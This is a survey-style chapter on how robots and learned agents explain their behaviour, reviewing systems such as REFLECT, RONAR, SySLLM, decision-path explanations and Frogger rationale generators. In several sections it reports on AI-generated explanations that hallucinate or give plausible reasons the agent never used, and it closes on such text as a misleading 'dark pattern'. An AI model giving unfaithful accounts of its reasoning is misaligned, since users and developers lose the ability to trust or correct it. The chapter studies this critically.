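In the same live trial, a user asked ARMAR-7 whether it had reached the fridge, and it replied that it had not. When the user asked why, it replied that it had never tried. When the user asked both questions together, it replied that it had stopped before arriving because the navigation was aborted, and that the history did not document why it was aborted.

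The replies contradict each other because each question starts a new search without access to the previous one. The last reply is probably the most useful of the three, since it includes the abort and the fact that the reason is missing.

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) had already introduced a system that works out such reasons from a robot's recordings, and H-EMV borrowed the lower levels of its tree from that system. REFLECT first turns images, sound and the state of the gripper into text at three levels: everything the sensors picked up, the key events, and the scene at the end of each subgoal. GPT-4 then uses the text to check, in order, whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If one failed, GPT-4 explains what happened based on the events up to that point. If all of them succeeded but the task failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan.

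In one example the robot has to boil water. GPT-4 confirms that the robot picked up the pot, filled it and picked it up again, but finds that the pot did not reach the stove. The relevant entries are:

| Time | Action | What the sensors picked up |
|---|---|---|
| 00:34 | Pick up pot | Pot full of water; pot in gripper |
| 00:36 | Move to fourth burner | Nothing in gripper; sound of something dropping |
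| 00:44 | Put pot on fourth burner | Nothing in gripper |

GPT-4's explanation is that the robot dropped the full pot at 00:36. This is a sensible reading, and the sound is important evidence for it. But the explanation leaves out the empty pot on the countertop, which is also listed in the entry for 00:36 and is hard to reconcile with a full pot falling to the floor. This discrepancy may be a side effect of how the researchers staged the accident in the simulator.

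Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT on 100 failures they introduced into simulated tasks and 30 that a person produced by steering a real robot arm. Human judges decided whether each explanation was correct and informative. In simulation, where REFLECT had perfect object detection, the judges accepted 88% of its explanations when the robot had failed to carry out a step and 84% when the plan was wrong. In the real kitchen, where it depended on detection software, they accepted 69% and 79%.

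These percentages are based on only 30 real failures. Removing the sound lowered the 69% figure to 50%, a difference of three failures out of 16.

The step-by-step search also helped GPT-4 find more useful causes. In an egg-cooking task, GPT-4's explanation without the search was that the robot had no egg in its gripper. With the search, GPT-4 found that the robot had tried to pick up the egg while the fridge was closed.

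### RONAR: a running commentary

RONAR narrates while a robot is still working. Wang, Liang and colleagues (*I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, 2024) developed it on Stretch, a one-armed mobile robot that did chores such as putting a cup in the sink and microwaving food.

A typical run produced about 1,000 snapshots of sensor data, far too many to narrate. RONAR picks out *key events* by adding up unusually large changes in the camera image and in the robot's joints and position. When the total passes a threshold, RONAR marks a key event and resets the total to zero. It also marks one whenever the robot moves to a new step of its plan. The researchers chose a threshold that left about 30 snapshots per run.

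This selection can leave out the moment of failure. Only 62% of failures happened within 1.5 seconds of a key event. For the rest, the narrator has to infer what went wrong from the situation before or after.

For each key event, a language model summarises the surroundings, the state of the robot's body and the progress of the plan. It then writes the next piece of narration, with the earlier pieces as part of its input so that it doesn't repeat itself. The user can choose between three modes:

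- **Alert** reports only what needs the user's attention.
- **Info** gives a short description without numbers or the names of parts.
- **Debug** includes all the details, such as an arm at 19.23% of its full extension.

These modes resemble CoBot's settings for abstraction and specificity, except that a language model determines what counts as important. The model can also make claims that its data don't support. In the paper's example of a good narration, the robot is opening a microwave and the text reads "there are no other objects detected nearby, ensuring a clear path". RONAR ignores objects beyond a certain distance, and its detector can miss things, so an empty list of detected objects does not guarantee a clear path.

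Wang and colleagues collected 70 runs with more than 70 failures and had experts write down the cause of each failure and how to recover from it. RONAR was about 11% better than REFLECT at explaining failures and at predicting them, and about equal at identifying when they occurred. But the Stretch robot has no microphone, so REFLECT ran without the sound that had helped it in its own tests.

In one study, 24 people each diagnosed four failures, using a different display for each. The displays were plain video, video with graphs of the sensor data, RONAR's interface without narration, and the full interface with alert and info narrations. Participants located and explained failures most accurately with the full interface, and took much less time than with plain video. Adding sensor graphs to the video did not improve their accuracy.

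The narration helped most when the cause of a failure was out of view. In one run, the arm hit a chair that the camera didn't show, and most participants thought the robot could not find the sink. RONAR had noted the extended arm and warned of a possible obstruction.

Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that narration makes people more efficient at helping a robot recover. That seems likely, since someone who knows what is wrong can start fixing it sooner. But the participants didn't have to get the robot going again, so the study measured only diagnosis. Experts also compared the system's suggested recovery steps with the written instructions, but this didn't test whether people could carry out the suggested steps.

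### Diagnosing a failure and reporting a decision

REFLECT's explanations are post hoc, since GPT-4 reads the recording only after the robot has finished. This hardly matters for the dropped pot. The robot never decided to drop it, so a correct explanation only has to identify what caused the drop, as a mechanic would explain why a car broke down.

In another example, the failure came from a decision. The robot put the pot on the fourth burner but switched on the second. REFLECT correctly identified the mismatch, but that does not explain why the plan specified the second burner. The researchers had introduced the faults in the simulated failures themselves, and a person was steering the arm in the real kitchen, so neither set of failures could test whether an explanation gave the robot's own reasons.

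The tests provided some evidence that the diagnoses were right. REFLECT also uses GPT-4 to write a new plan for finishing the task, and the researchers ran these plans in the simulator. When the robot had failed to carry out a step, the new plans succeeded 79% of the time if GPT-4 had the diagnosis and 42% if it didn't. When the original plan was wrong, the figures were 81% and 56%.

This resembles an intervention test, because the new plan acts on the stated cause and the simulator shows whether that helps. But it tests what caused the failure, not why the robot made its original choice. A successful repair also does not prove the diagnosis was correct, since many plans worked without any explanation.

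RONAR has better access to the robot's decisions because Stretch was running its own software. RONAR's planning summary includes the steps so far and whether each one succeeded. A reader can use this record and the program's rules to check a narrated explanation, such as that the robot is looking for the cup again because the first attempt failed. RONAR's account of the chair collision is still an inference from the arm's position and movement.

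ARMAR-7's software could likewise have stored a reason when it aborted the trip to the fridge. This might not take much. The inspection arm, for example, leaves a case to its human partner whenever its confidence in its judgement falls below a threshold. If it stored both values each time, a simple template could give the actual reason, such as "I left this one to you because I was only 60% sure."

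## Explaining a learned policy from its observed behaviour

The inspection arm could give its reason because a programmer had written a rule with a threshold. Many agents instead get their policy from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. If the learned policy is a neural network, it contains no written rule to report.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) describes a small network of this kind, which has to find a key and unlock a door in a grid of squares. It takes in 2,835 numbers that encode the squares in view and the task, passes them through two layers of 64 units, and produces six probabilities, one for each possible action. A log could store all these numbers, but a probability of 80% for "turn left", for example, would only record the decision without explaining it. Some of the units may well respond to keys,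 but the network contains no statement like "I am turning left because the key is there" that a template could print.

A second system has to work out a description from what the agent does. This method works for any agent, whatever its internal design, but the description is a guess that someone has to check.

### When do you go west?

In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) built a system that answers questions about a robot's general habits. They applied it to controllers made of if-then code, controllers that had learned a table of values, and neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

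The system first builds a behavioural model by observing the controller run. The model records the situations the robot was in, the action it took in each, and the situation that followed. Programmers also supply a list of concepts, each of which is true or false of any situation and has a matching English phrase. The system needs these concepts to give an answer, since a situation may otherwise be only a list of sensor readings.

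Suppose the delivery robot from the introduction reaches the junction between the two corridors, and its programmers have supplied three concepts. Observation produces this table:

| East corridor blocked? | Carrying a parcel? | Battery low? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | East |
| No | No | Yes | Charger |
| No | Yes | No | East |
| No | Yes | Yes | East |
| Yes | No | No | West |
| Yes | No | Yes | Charger |
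| Yes | Yes | No | West |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | West |

Someone asks, "When do you go west?" The program collects the three rows that end in "West". Read aloud, they would make a long answer with nine conditions, so the program looks for a shorter expression that is true of these rows and false of all the others. Write B for a blocked corridor, P for a parcel and L for a low battery, with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". The rows are:

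(B ∧ ¬P ∧ ¬L) ∨ (B ∧ P ∧ ¬L) ∨ (B ∧ P ∧ L)

The first two differ only in whether there is a parcel, so the parcel makes no difference and they merge into B ∧ ¬L. The last two differ only in whether the battery is low, so they merge into B ∧ P. Together these give B ∧ (P ∨ ¬L), which in English is "I go west when the east corridor is blocked and either I have a parcel or my battery is not low."

The system handles two other forms of question with the same model:

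- **"What do you do when your battery is low?"** The program selects the rows where that concept is true and describes the actions in them. "If I have no parcel, I go to the charger. If I have one, I go west when the east corridor is blocked and east when it is not."
- **"Why didn't you go west?"** The program compares the present situation with similar ones in which the robot does go west, and reports the difference. If the robot had a parcel and a full battery, the answer is "Because the east corridor was not blocked."

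Hayes and Shah intended these answers to help people who work alongside robots, including non-experts who need to find a fault. For example, if a robot keeps stopping halfway through deliveries, a worker who is told that it goes to the charger only when it has no parcel could guess that its battery is running out.

The answers can only use the concepts that people have supplied. If the robot follows the rule about 14:05 and nobody has supplied a concept for the time of day, no answer can mention it. A long list of concepts is also a problem, because the robot's observed behaviour will cover few of the possible combinations. Three concepts allow eight combinations, while twenty allow more than a million.

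### A decision path for a language model

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, wanted explanations in freer language than templates allow, without having to collect thousands of human explanations like those the developers of a game-playing agent had collected. Their three-step method gives a language model a short list of facts that seem to have mattered to the agent's choice.

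**Copying the policy.** The program trains a *decision tree* to imitate the agent. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain room contains rubble, and each answer leads to another test or to an action. The program looks for the tree that disagrees least with the agent:

π̂ = argmin E[L(s, a, π)], over all π in Π

Here Π is the set of permitted trees, s is a situation, a is the agent's action in it, and L is the penalty for a tree π that would act differently. A tree trained only on the agent's own journeys would do badly once a mistake took it somewhere the agent never goes. The program therefore lets the tree act, adds the situations it reaches to the training data, and retrains it. This normally requires finding out what the agent would do in those situations, which an outsider with only a recording could not do.

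**Extracting the path.** To explain an action, the program follows the decision tree from the first test to that action and records each test and its result. This list is called the *decision path*.

The language model writes the explanation using a description of the environment, a definition of a decision path, three examples explained by a human expert, and the new path and action. Its instructions include a warning that the agent may not be acting optimally.

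One example shows how much interpretation the last step involves. An engineer in a search-and-rescue game moves east to room (1, 2). The path has 32 entries, nearly all negative, such as "engineer is not in room (3, 2)". Two entries mention rubble, in rooms (2, 2) and (3, 4). The expert explains that the engineer seems to be looking for rubble and may be heading for room (2, 2). That is a sensible reading, but the tree contains only tests and actions, so the expert has to supply the goal, as the language model does for a new path.

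### Tests on agents with known goals

The main test environment was that search-and-rescue game, which has 20 rooms. An engineer can remove rubble and a medic can rescue victims, some of whom are hidden under rubble. Zhang and colleagues used agents with three kinds of behaviour. "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, "search" agents explore every room first, and "fixed" agents ignore everything and follow a set pattern of moves. Zhang and colleagues also used two smaller environments, a version of Pacman and a grid in which the agent has to reach a red ball among other objects.

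The researchers wrote the rules that produced the behaviour in all three environments. This let them check explanations against the agent's real goal, which nobody could do with a typical neural network. But the evaluation did not include the kind of agent the method is meant for, and a tree probably copies simple rules more easily than it copies a network.

The copies were still imperfect. The tree chose the same action as the agent 83% to 100% of the time in the search-and-rescue game, 78% in Pacman and 75% in the red-ball task. The system gives an explanation only when the two agree, so it would have given none for about a quarter of the moves in the red-ball task. This rule removes some obvious errors, but the tree and the agent can still choose the same action for different reasons.

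For comparison, the researchers also had the language model write explanations from a sample of the agent's past situations and actions, or from the current situation alone. GPT-4o then ranked the three explanations of each move by comparing them with the true explanation. The path-based explanations usually ranked first. One exception was correctness in Pacman when GPT-4 wrote the explanations. Those based on the current situation alone ranked first 40% of the time, and the path-based ones 32%.

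A person also graded GPT-4's explanations of the search-and-rescue game. The table shows how often the explanations identified the agent's strategy. It also includes hallucination rates for an earlier version of the work, from *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023). "Ambiguous" means that a rescue agent and a search agent would have made the same move.

| Agent and situation | Strategy identified, with path | Strategy identified, situation only | Hallucination, with path | Hallucination, situation only |
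|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, distant goal | 70% | 25% | 12% | 38% |
| Rescue, goal one step away | 100% | 90% | 0% | 12% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 70% | 5% | 32% |
| Search, distant goal | 90% | 20% | 15% | 60% |
| Search, goal one step away | 100% | 40% | 8% | 32% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 15% | 22% |
| Fixed pattern | 80% | 0% | 5% | 30% |

The path's contribution is clearest in the ambiguous cases. Without it, GPT-4's explanations treated rescuing people as the goal of an agent in a rescue game. This was a good guess for rescue agents but never right for search agents. When GPT-4 was given samples of past behaviour, its explanations still identified none of the ambiguous search cases. These explanations could also contain more hallucinations than those written from the situation alone, for example 57% against 30% for the fixed pattern. The researchers think that GPT-4 made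 more cautious claims when it had less information.

The path was less useful for identifying which room an agent was heading for. When a search agent had a distant goal, GPT-4 recognised the strategy in 90% of cases but named the right destination in only 25%. Each percentage for strategy or destination is based on only 20 moves, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 90% and zero is too large to explain by chance.

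### Twenty-nine people predict the next move

A good explanation of a policy should help a reader predict what the agent will do next. Unlike a rating, a prediction has a correct answer, and a tester can check it without knowing the agent's internal reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues first tried this with GPT-4, which predicted the agent's next move from its own path-based explanation with 80% to 95% accuracy in most of the rescue and search conditions. But accuracy fell to 40% for rescue agents that were about to reach their goal. The path covers only the tests behind the current action, so it contains little information about what comes after the goal.

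The researchers then recruited 29 people, mainly university students. Each participant watched an animation of an agent's moves and predicted the next move. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false, and predicted again. The explanation was based on the path, based on samples of past behaviour, produced by putting the path into a template, or written by a human expert.

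Participants predicted more accurately with the path-based explanations than with the sample-based ones, the template or no explanation. All three differences were statistically significant, with reported odds ratios of about 4, 14 and 18. An odds ratio of 4 would raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, and a ratio of 14 would raise it from 50% to 93%. The main text and the appendix match the ratios to different comparisons, so the size of the benefit over having no explanation is unclear.

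The path-based explanations did not differ significantly from the expert's. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the test used only 16 pairs of predictions in which one was right and the other wrong.

Participants were told to base their prediction on the explanation, and some explanations come close to giving the answer. A reader who learns that the engineer is moving east to get closer to rubble in the next room can simply predict another move east. The study therefore shows that the explanations contained useful information about the next move, but it is less informative about whether participants understood the policy well enough to predict moves in a different part of the building.

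Their preferences followed a different pattern. In a separate task, participants saw two explanations and chose the one that helped them more. They clearly preferred the path-based explanations to the template, and the expert's explanations to the path-based ones. They had no significant preference between the path-based and sample-based explanations.

In the 2023 study, 40 people preferred the path-based explanations to the sample-based ones and did not prefer the expert's, but neither result held up in 2025.

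In interviews, some participants admitted that a sample-based explanation they had rated as equal or better didn't match the agent's strategy. They reasoned that it could have been right for some other agent. Jacovi and Goldberg warned of this problem when they argued against using human ratings to measure faithfulness.

### Did the hallucinations matter?

Participants had marked the statements they thought were false, so the researchers could separate the hallucinations people noticed from those that were really there.

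| | Effect on predicting the next move | Effect on preference |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations really present | No significant effect in any comparison | Lowered preference for the path-based text against the template only |
| Hallucinations participants believed they saw | Lowered accuracy only in the comparison with the expert's text | Lowered preference for the path-based text against the template only |

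Prediction may have been unaffected because a false statement can be irrelevant to the next move. If an explanation correctly places a victim to the west but wrongly adds that every other room is empty, a reader will still predict that the medic goes west. But someone who used the same explanation to decide which rooms still needed searching could make a serious mistake.

Zhang and colleagues' data do not quite support their conclusion that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. They found no significant link between the statements participants marked and the real hallucinations. The odds ratio was 1.6, where 1 would mean no link, but the standard error they report is compatible with values from about 0.26 to 10. The participants may have been guessing, or they may have been fairly good at detecting hallucinations, and a larger study would be needed to tell. The practical advice to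 prevent hallucinations instead of leaving readers to catch them is sensible either way.

### SySLLM: a whole policy in prose

A decision path explains one move at a time. Someone choosing between two agents would rather know how each of them generally behaves. A common way to show this is a video of selected moments. One such method, HIGHLIGHTS, scores the importance of a situation s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

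where Q(s, a) is the reward the agent expects in the long run if it takes action a. The score is high when a wrong move would be costly. Viewers still have to work out for themselves what the clips have in common.

SySLLM uses a language model to summarise a learned policy from its observed behaviour. A rule-based program describes each observation and action in words, and the system records 50 complete attempts at the task along with the rewards. GPT-4 Turbo receives this log, a description of the task, and a list of things to look for, such as recurring patterns, efficiency and how far the agent can see. It writes ten summaries. The system converts each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averages the lists, and picks the summary fifth closest to the average, as a compromise between general and specific statements.

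Admoni and colleagues tested seven agents in five grid environments. Six were trained neural networks, which makes the test more realistic than one using agents with hand-written rules. The seventh acted at random, and the summary of its behaviour correctly described it as unstructured and included the repeated opening and closing of doors.

For each of the six trained agents, three graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video and wrote their own summaries. SySLLM's summaries included an average of 81% of the students' points, with a partial match counted as half. The students also judged the points that only SySLLM had made, and on the same scoring, 82% of all its points counted as correct.

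Admoni and colleagues take this as a sign that hallucinations were minimal, which seems too favourable given that almost a fifth of the credit was missing. All three experts rejected the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The experts, like SySLLM, were inferring the policy from behaviour, so their agreement shows that SySLLM interprets behaviour much as a specialist would. Even with better scores, both could be wrong about the cause.

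The summary of the agent that looks for a key contains an error of this sort. It correctly describes the agent as turning toward a key or door once it comes into view, and as usually taking 15 to 25 steps. The agent could see every square in front of it, however far away, but the summary concludes that it has a limited range of vision and must move closer to distant objects to detect them, and suggests that a wider field of vision might help. The other trained agent in the same environment could see only a three-by-three area. The summary also refers to 70 attempts when the log contained 50, possibly because 70 was the maximum number of steps in the task description.

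In the user study, 192 people watched a longer video of an agent and rated a SySLLM text summary and a HIGHLIGHTS video of it. They rated SySLLM higher on every question, including accuracy, and 75.5% thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Participants then matched a summary to one of three short videos of different agents. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the SySLLM summary were more confident in their answers.

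The participants' comments suggest why the text was so popular. One wrote that the summary explained why the agent sometimes turned unexpectedly in the video. Another believed the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. The agent had no such code. GPT-4 Turbo had described a pattern in the agent's movements, and the participant mistook this description for the agent's program.

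### Good predictions with the wrong reason

A test based on prediction alone would have favoured the worse explanations of the fixed-pattern agents in the search-and-rescue game. Given samples of past behaviour, GPT-4 predicted the agents' next move correctly 65% of the time because it identified that they moved north and south, but it never gave the right reason for the move. When given the decision path, it identified in 80% of cases that the agent was following a set pattern, but predicted only 40% of the next moves correctly.

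Zhang and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees that their explanations match the agent's actual decision process. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) already described the path only as rules that the agent "may have reasoned with". In 2025, they argued that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People predict what other people, pets and robots will do from rough ideas about what those others want, and these ideas help even when they are wrong about the underlying process.

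An explanation based on observed behaviour works well for someone who works next to the robot. A medic who needs to know whether the robot engineer will clear the next room or move on doesn't need to know how its network computes the choice. The explanation is less useful to someone who wants to repair the agent or use it somewhere new, because a description that fits past behaviour may stop fitting when conditions change.

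The 2023 paper contains an example of the first problem. A user asks why the medic did not consider a victim in room (2, 2), and GPT-4 answers that the information may have been missing from the observation, or that the medic ignored it, which could be a flaw in its decision-making. Both suggestions rest on the victim's absence from the decision path. GPT-4 doesn't mention the possibility that the agent did take the victim into account and the tree failed to copy that part of its policy. In that case, a developer who trusted the answer could spend days looking for a fault in the agent instead of the tree.

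Removing the victim and observing the original agent would be a better test. If the medic then moved differently, the victim had affected its decision, whether or not the victim appeared in the tree's path.

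## A game-playing agent trained to explain itself as a human would

Zhang and colleagues worked from behaviour partly to avoid collecting thousands of explanations from people. A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology had collected such explanations for an agent that plays *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then jumps from log to log across a river.

The agent learned the game by tabular Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that stores Q(s, a), the expected long-run reward for move a in situation s, in a table. To play, the agent looks up its situation and picks the move with the highest value:

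move = argmax Q(s, a), over all moves a

A faithful answer to "Why did you go right?" would be that "right" had the highest value in that row of the table. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) doubted that this answer would mean much to anyone outside AI, so they trained a second program to give the reason a human player might give for the same move.

### The argument for plausible reasons

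In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Riedl (2019), a member of the Frogger group, points out that nobody knows which neural activity led to a decision. People who have to explain one invent a story that fits what they know about themselves, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did with the stockings. Listeners accept such stories without taking them for exact records. Riedl thinks a machine can give non-experts similar explanations.

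The group expected that people without technical training would understand a rationale and might feel more at ease with an agent that talks as they do. It also expected an agent to produce rationales quickly enough to give them while working alongside a person. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) acknowledge giving up "an accurate view of agent decision-making" in exchange. The group also dropped the name "rationalization", partly because it can suggest making excuses.

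The method's inventors never claimed that it exposes the agent's workings, so it would be unfair to criticise it for failing to do so. But the 2019 paper also says that rationales "still provide insights about why an agent made a decision", which is a claim about the agent and could be false.

### A first version with partly artificial sentences

For the 2017 version, 12 people played Frogger while thinking aloud, which produced 225 explanations of moves. These were too few to train a network, so the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences. Which rule applies depends on the move and the situations before and after it. The researchers then trained the network to learn which kind of sentence goes with which situation.

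The researchers tested the network on examples they had kept out of training. They matched each sentence it produced to the grammar rule most likely to have generated it, and counted the sentence as correct if the test example came from the same rule. On three maps with different numbers of cars and logs, the network was correct 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for a program that always used the most common rule.

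This shows that the network could fit its words to the situation. But the correct answers came from rules for what a human player would say, so we could learn nothing about the agent's table of values from even a perfect score.

In a second experiment, 53 people imagined they were confined to a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch their food. They watched three robots succeed and fail at this task in a redecorated version of Frogger. The robots moved identically and differed only in what they communicated. One gave rationales, another announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numerical utility values. Participants were most satisfied with the rationales and least with the numbers, and all the differences were statistically significant. One participant wrote that the robot with the rationales "felt like a friend rather than a robot", though another complained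 that it talked too much.

If the numbers came from the agent's own table, people gave the lowest rank to the only robot that showed what determined its moves. Their ranking was reasonable, because someone waiting for food can learn little from a bare number. But it shows that people can be less satisfied with a faithful explanation than with an unfaithful one.

### Sixty people explain their moves

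For the 2019 version, Ehsan and colleagues replaced the artificial sentences with explanations from human players. They built a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after every move and turned on the microphone so the player could explain the move. Speech-recognition software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct it immediately or while reviewing the whole game afterwards. Players who repeated a move for the same reason could reuse their last explanation. Sixty people supplied more than 2,000 pairs of actions and explanations, in sessions averaging about 36 minutes. Researchers on self-driving cars have also trained explanation systems on explanations from human annotators.

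The group then trained an *encoder-decoder network*, a design that was common in machine translation. The encoder turns a sequence of symbols into numbers, and the decoder turns the numbers into a sentence, one word at a time. The input symbols stand for the objects on the board and the frog's position, latest move and remaining lives. The output is an explanation in the style of the players.

After the agent has chosen a move, the network receives the move and the situation, but not the values in the agent's table, and produces words that players used in similar cases. Two agents that made the same move in the same situation for different reasons would therefore get the same rationale. This limitation comes from the same design that lets the method work with any kind of agent, which Ehsan and colleagues count as an advantage.

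The researchers trained the network on the players' transcripts without cleaning them further. In one generated rationale, the frog plans to jump off "if the law goes to the right of the screen". "Law" is almost certainly a speech-recognition error for "log" that the players missed and the network learned.

### Two reasons for the same move

The group trained the network in two versions. The *focused-view* generator received only a window of 7 by 7 squares around the frog. The group had found that a Q-learning agent could play well with this view, so the generator had the same information that the agent needed. The *complete-view* generator received the whole board. During its training, the group also replaced 20% of the squares at random with dummy values to stop it from relying on coincidences. Any difference between the two versions could therefore come from the wider view, the random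 replacement or both.

The focused-view rationale for a move to the right was "I had cars to the left and in front of me", so the frog had to go right to avoid them. The complete-view rationale for the same kind of move was "I moved right to be more centered", which would leave more time to react to a car from either side.

The focused-view rationale describes an escape from immediate danger, while the complete-view rationale describes a precaution against cars that may come later. A player could sensibly give either explanation. An agent could have moved for either reason, for both or for neither, and a reader can't tell which from the wording.

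### How 128 people rated the rationales

In the perception study, 128 people watched five short videos, each of a single move. Three rationales accompanied every move:

- **Random:** an explanation picked at random from the players' explanations.
- **Exemplary:** the players' explanation that three researchers agreed was the best for that move.
- **Candidate:** the network's own rationale. Half the participants saw the focused-view version and half the complete-view version.

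Participants used four five-point scales to judge whether each rationale made them confident in the character's ability to do its task, looked as if a human had made it, adequately justified the action, and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Explanations from both versions of the network scored significantly higher than the random ones on all four scales, and the exemplary explanations scored higher than both. The researchers admit that the random baseline was easy to beat, since an explanation picked at random may mention trucks when the frog is on the river. Beating it still showed that the network's text made sense in context.

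The complete-view rationales scored closer to the exemplary ones than the focused-view rationales did, partly because participants unexpectedly gave the exemplary ones lower scores when they appeared next to complete-view rationales than next to focused-view ones. Participants were probably rating the three texts relative to one another, so the scores are not a fixed measure of each text's quality.

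The understanding scale also measured only whether people felt they understood the agent. They never had to predict its next move, as Zhang and colleagues' participants later did, so someone with a completely mistaken idea of the agent could still have given the rationale the highest score.

### Five qualities behind the ratings

Participants also had to explain their ratings in writing. From these comments, the researchers identified five qualities that mattered to people:

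| Quality | What the rationale does | Scales it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual accuracy | Describes the relevant events on the board correctly | Confidence, justification, understanding |
| Intelligibility | Reads coherently, with few errors | Confidence, human-likeness |
| Awareness | Shows a grasp of the game's rules | Confidence, justification |
| Relatability | Justifies the move in a way readers can identify with | Human-likeness, understanding |
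| Strategic detail | Shows foresight and planning | Confidence, human-likeness |

Several participants took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others thought that only a human could write without errors. Participants also disagreed about strategic detail, because some associated logical planning with computers.

Contextual accuracy is the only one of the five qualities that involves checking a rationale against anything outside the text. Participants could see the board, and one lost confidence in rationales that mentioned an object that wasn't there, so the ratings include a rough check on whether a rationale described the situation correctly. But participants could not see the agent's reasons, and none of the five qualities concerns whether the stated reason was the real one.

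### Whole-board rationales win the comparison

In the preference study, another 65 people compared the focused-view and complete-view rationales directly. They chose the style that gave them more confidence in the agent. They also imagined a companion robot that had just made a mistake, or had done something unexpected but not wrong, and chose the style they would want it to use to explain itself.

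| Question | Focused view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the agent | 15 | 48 |
| After a failure | 17 | 46 |
| After unexpected behaviour | 18 | 45 |

Each row adds up to 63, and the paper doesn't account for the other two participants. All three preferences were statistically significant.

People who preferred the complete view mostly cited its detail and its apparent foresight. Some put up with clumsy grammar to get the extra information. Those who preferred the focused view liked its simplicity, and some thought looking at one step at a time would make mistakes easier to find.

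The participants' comments also suggest that they took the rationales to be the agent's actual reasoning. One said they would be able to "fix a problem within that reasoning" after a failure. Another expected to catch mistakes early by knowing what the agent was planning. Both would be excellent uses for a faithful explanation, but a rationale may describe reasoning that the agent never did.

### Whose move was it?

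The five moves that people rated came from human players, not the agent. Ehsan and colleagues fed these moves into the network to produce the rationales. Participants who expressed confidence in the character's abilities were therefore judging a person's moves, accompanied by rationales from a network trained on other people's explanations.

The ratings cannot show whether the rationales matched the learning agent's reasons, because the agent had made no decision to explain. Any real reasons for the moves were those of the human players. This limitation matters little if the aim is to find out what kind of text people like.

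The preference for the complete view makes this problem worse. An agent that sees only 49 squares cannot take account of a truck outside them, so a complete-view rationale that cited such a truck would give a false reason for the agent's move, however sensible it sounded. The same rationale might well have been true of the human players, who could see the whole board. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, a look back at the project, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) acknowledge that they expected the complete-view version to "use state information that the algorithm is not considering".

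Ehsan and Riedl describe the focused view as an accurate reflection of what the agent considers. It does match the information available to the agent, but the generator may use that information differently than the agent does. Suppose the frog moves right and the rationale gives a car on its left as the reason. "Right" might have had the highest value in the table even without the car.

It is equally doubtful that the foresight people liked describes this agent. Training builds long-term consequences into the table's values, so the agent's moves can look farsighted. But when it chooses a move, it only compares the values for its current situation and doesn't predict where the logs will be two jumps later. A rationale that includes such a plan describes how a human would play.

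One participant remarked that the complete-view rationale took "the entire picture" into account. The researchers welcomed this as evidence that the design had worked, because someone who knew nothing about the network had recognised which version of the text generator received the whole board. Someone could just as easily conclude that the agent received the whole board too, which would be wrong for an agent that plays from the small window.

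### How to test the reasons

To run an intervention test on the trained agent's own moves, researchers could remove the cars that a rationale cited and check whether the agent still moved right. Neither Frogger paper reports such a test, though it would have been fairly easy because the game is a simulation and the agent can replay any situation.

In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz of DeepMind define two degrees of faithfulness for a learning agent's reports. A report is *correlationally faithful* to the extent that the agent's behaviour is consistent with it, and *causally faithful* if changing the report would change the behaviour to match. A separate program that translates an agent's internal state into words can be correlationally faithful but never causally faithful, because nothing the agent does depends on those words. The Frogger generator has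 the same limitation, since rewriting its rationale would not change the frog's next jump.

Roy and colleagues worked with an agent that searches five virtual rooms for ducks with made-up names such as "dax". The agent has to remember which duck is in which room. Suppose it reports that the dax is in one room, and a tester changes the report to name a different room. If the report is causally faithful, the agent will go to the different room.

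Feeding the report back into the agent was not enough to achieve this, because the agent's memory already contained the same information and the agent could ignore the report. During training, the researchers therefore replaced the agent's memory with an earlier version but kept the current report. This made the report the agent's source for what it had learned in the meantime, so the agent had to learn to use it. According to Roy and colleagues, this produced faithful explanations. However, developers have to build the report into the agent, whereas they can attach a rationale generator to an existing agent.

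Riedl also co-wrote *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021), which describes an agent for text adventure games whose explanations are more closely linked to its decisions. The agent stores what it knows as a network of simple facts, and it explains a move by reporting the facts to which its policy gave the most weight. When it takes a jewelled egg from a nest, for example, the explanation is "egg is interactable". The explanation comes from the agent's own decision process, but a large weight doesn't prove that the agent would have acted differently without the fact.

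The researchers again asked people about the explanations' effect on confidence, their human-likeness and how well people understood them. Forty participants preferred them on all three counts to explanations made from words in the game's text. Answers on human-likeness and understanding were strongly correlated (0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This may mean that human-like explanations are easier to understand, or that people find it hard to judge the two separately.

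### The risk of misplaced trust

The main objection to rationales is that people will rely on them as if they were explanations. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) raises this objection to language models' statements about their own output. It warns that explanation-like text can make users confident in false statements, and that users may lose trust in the whole system once they find out. On this view, giving people such text when they expect an explanation is a "dark pattern", an interface design that misleads users.

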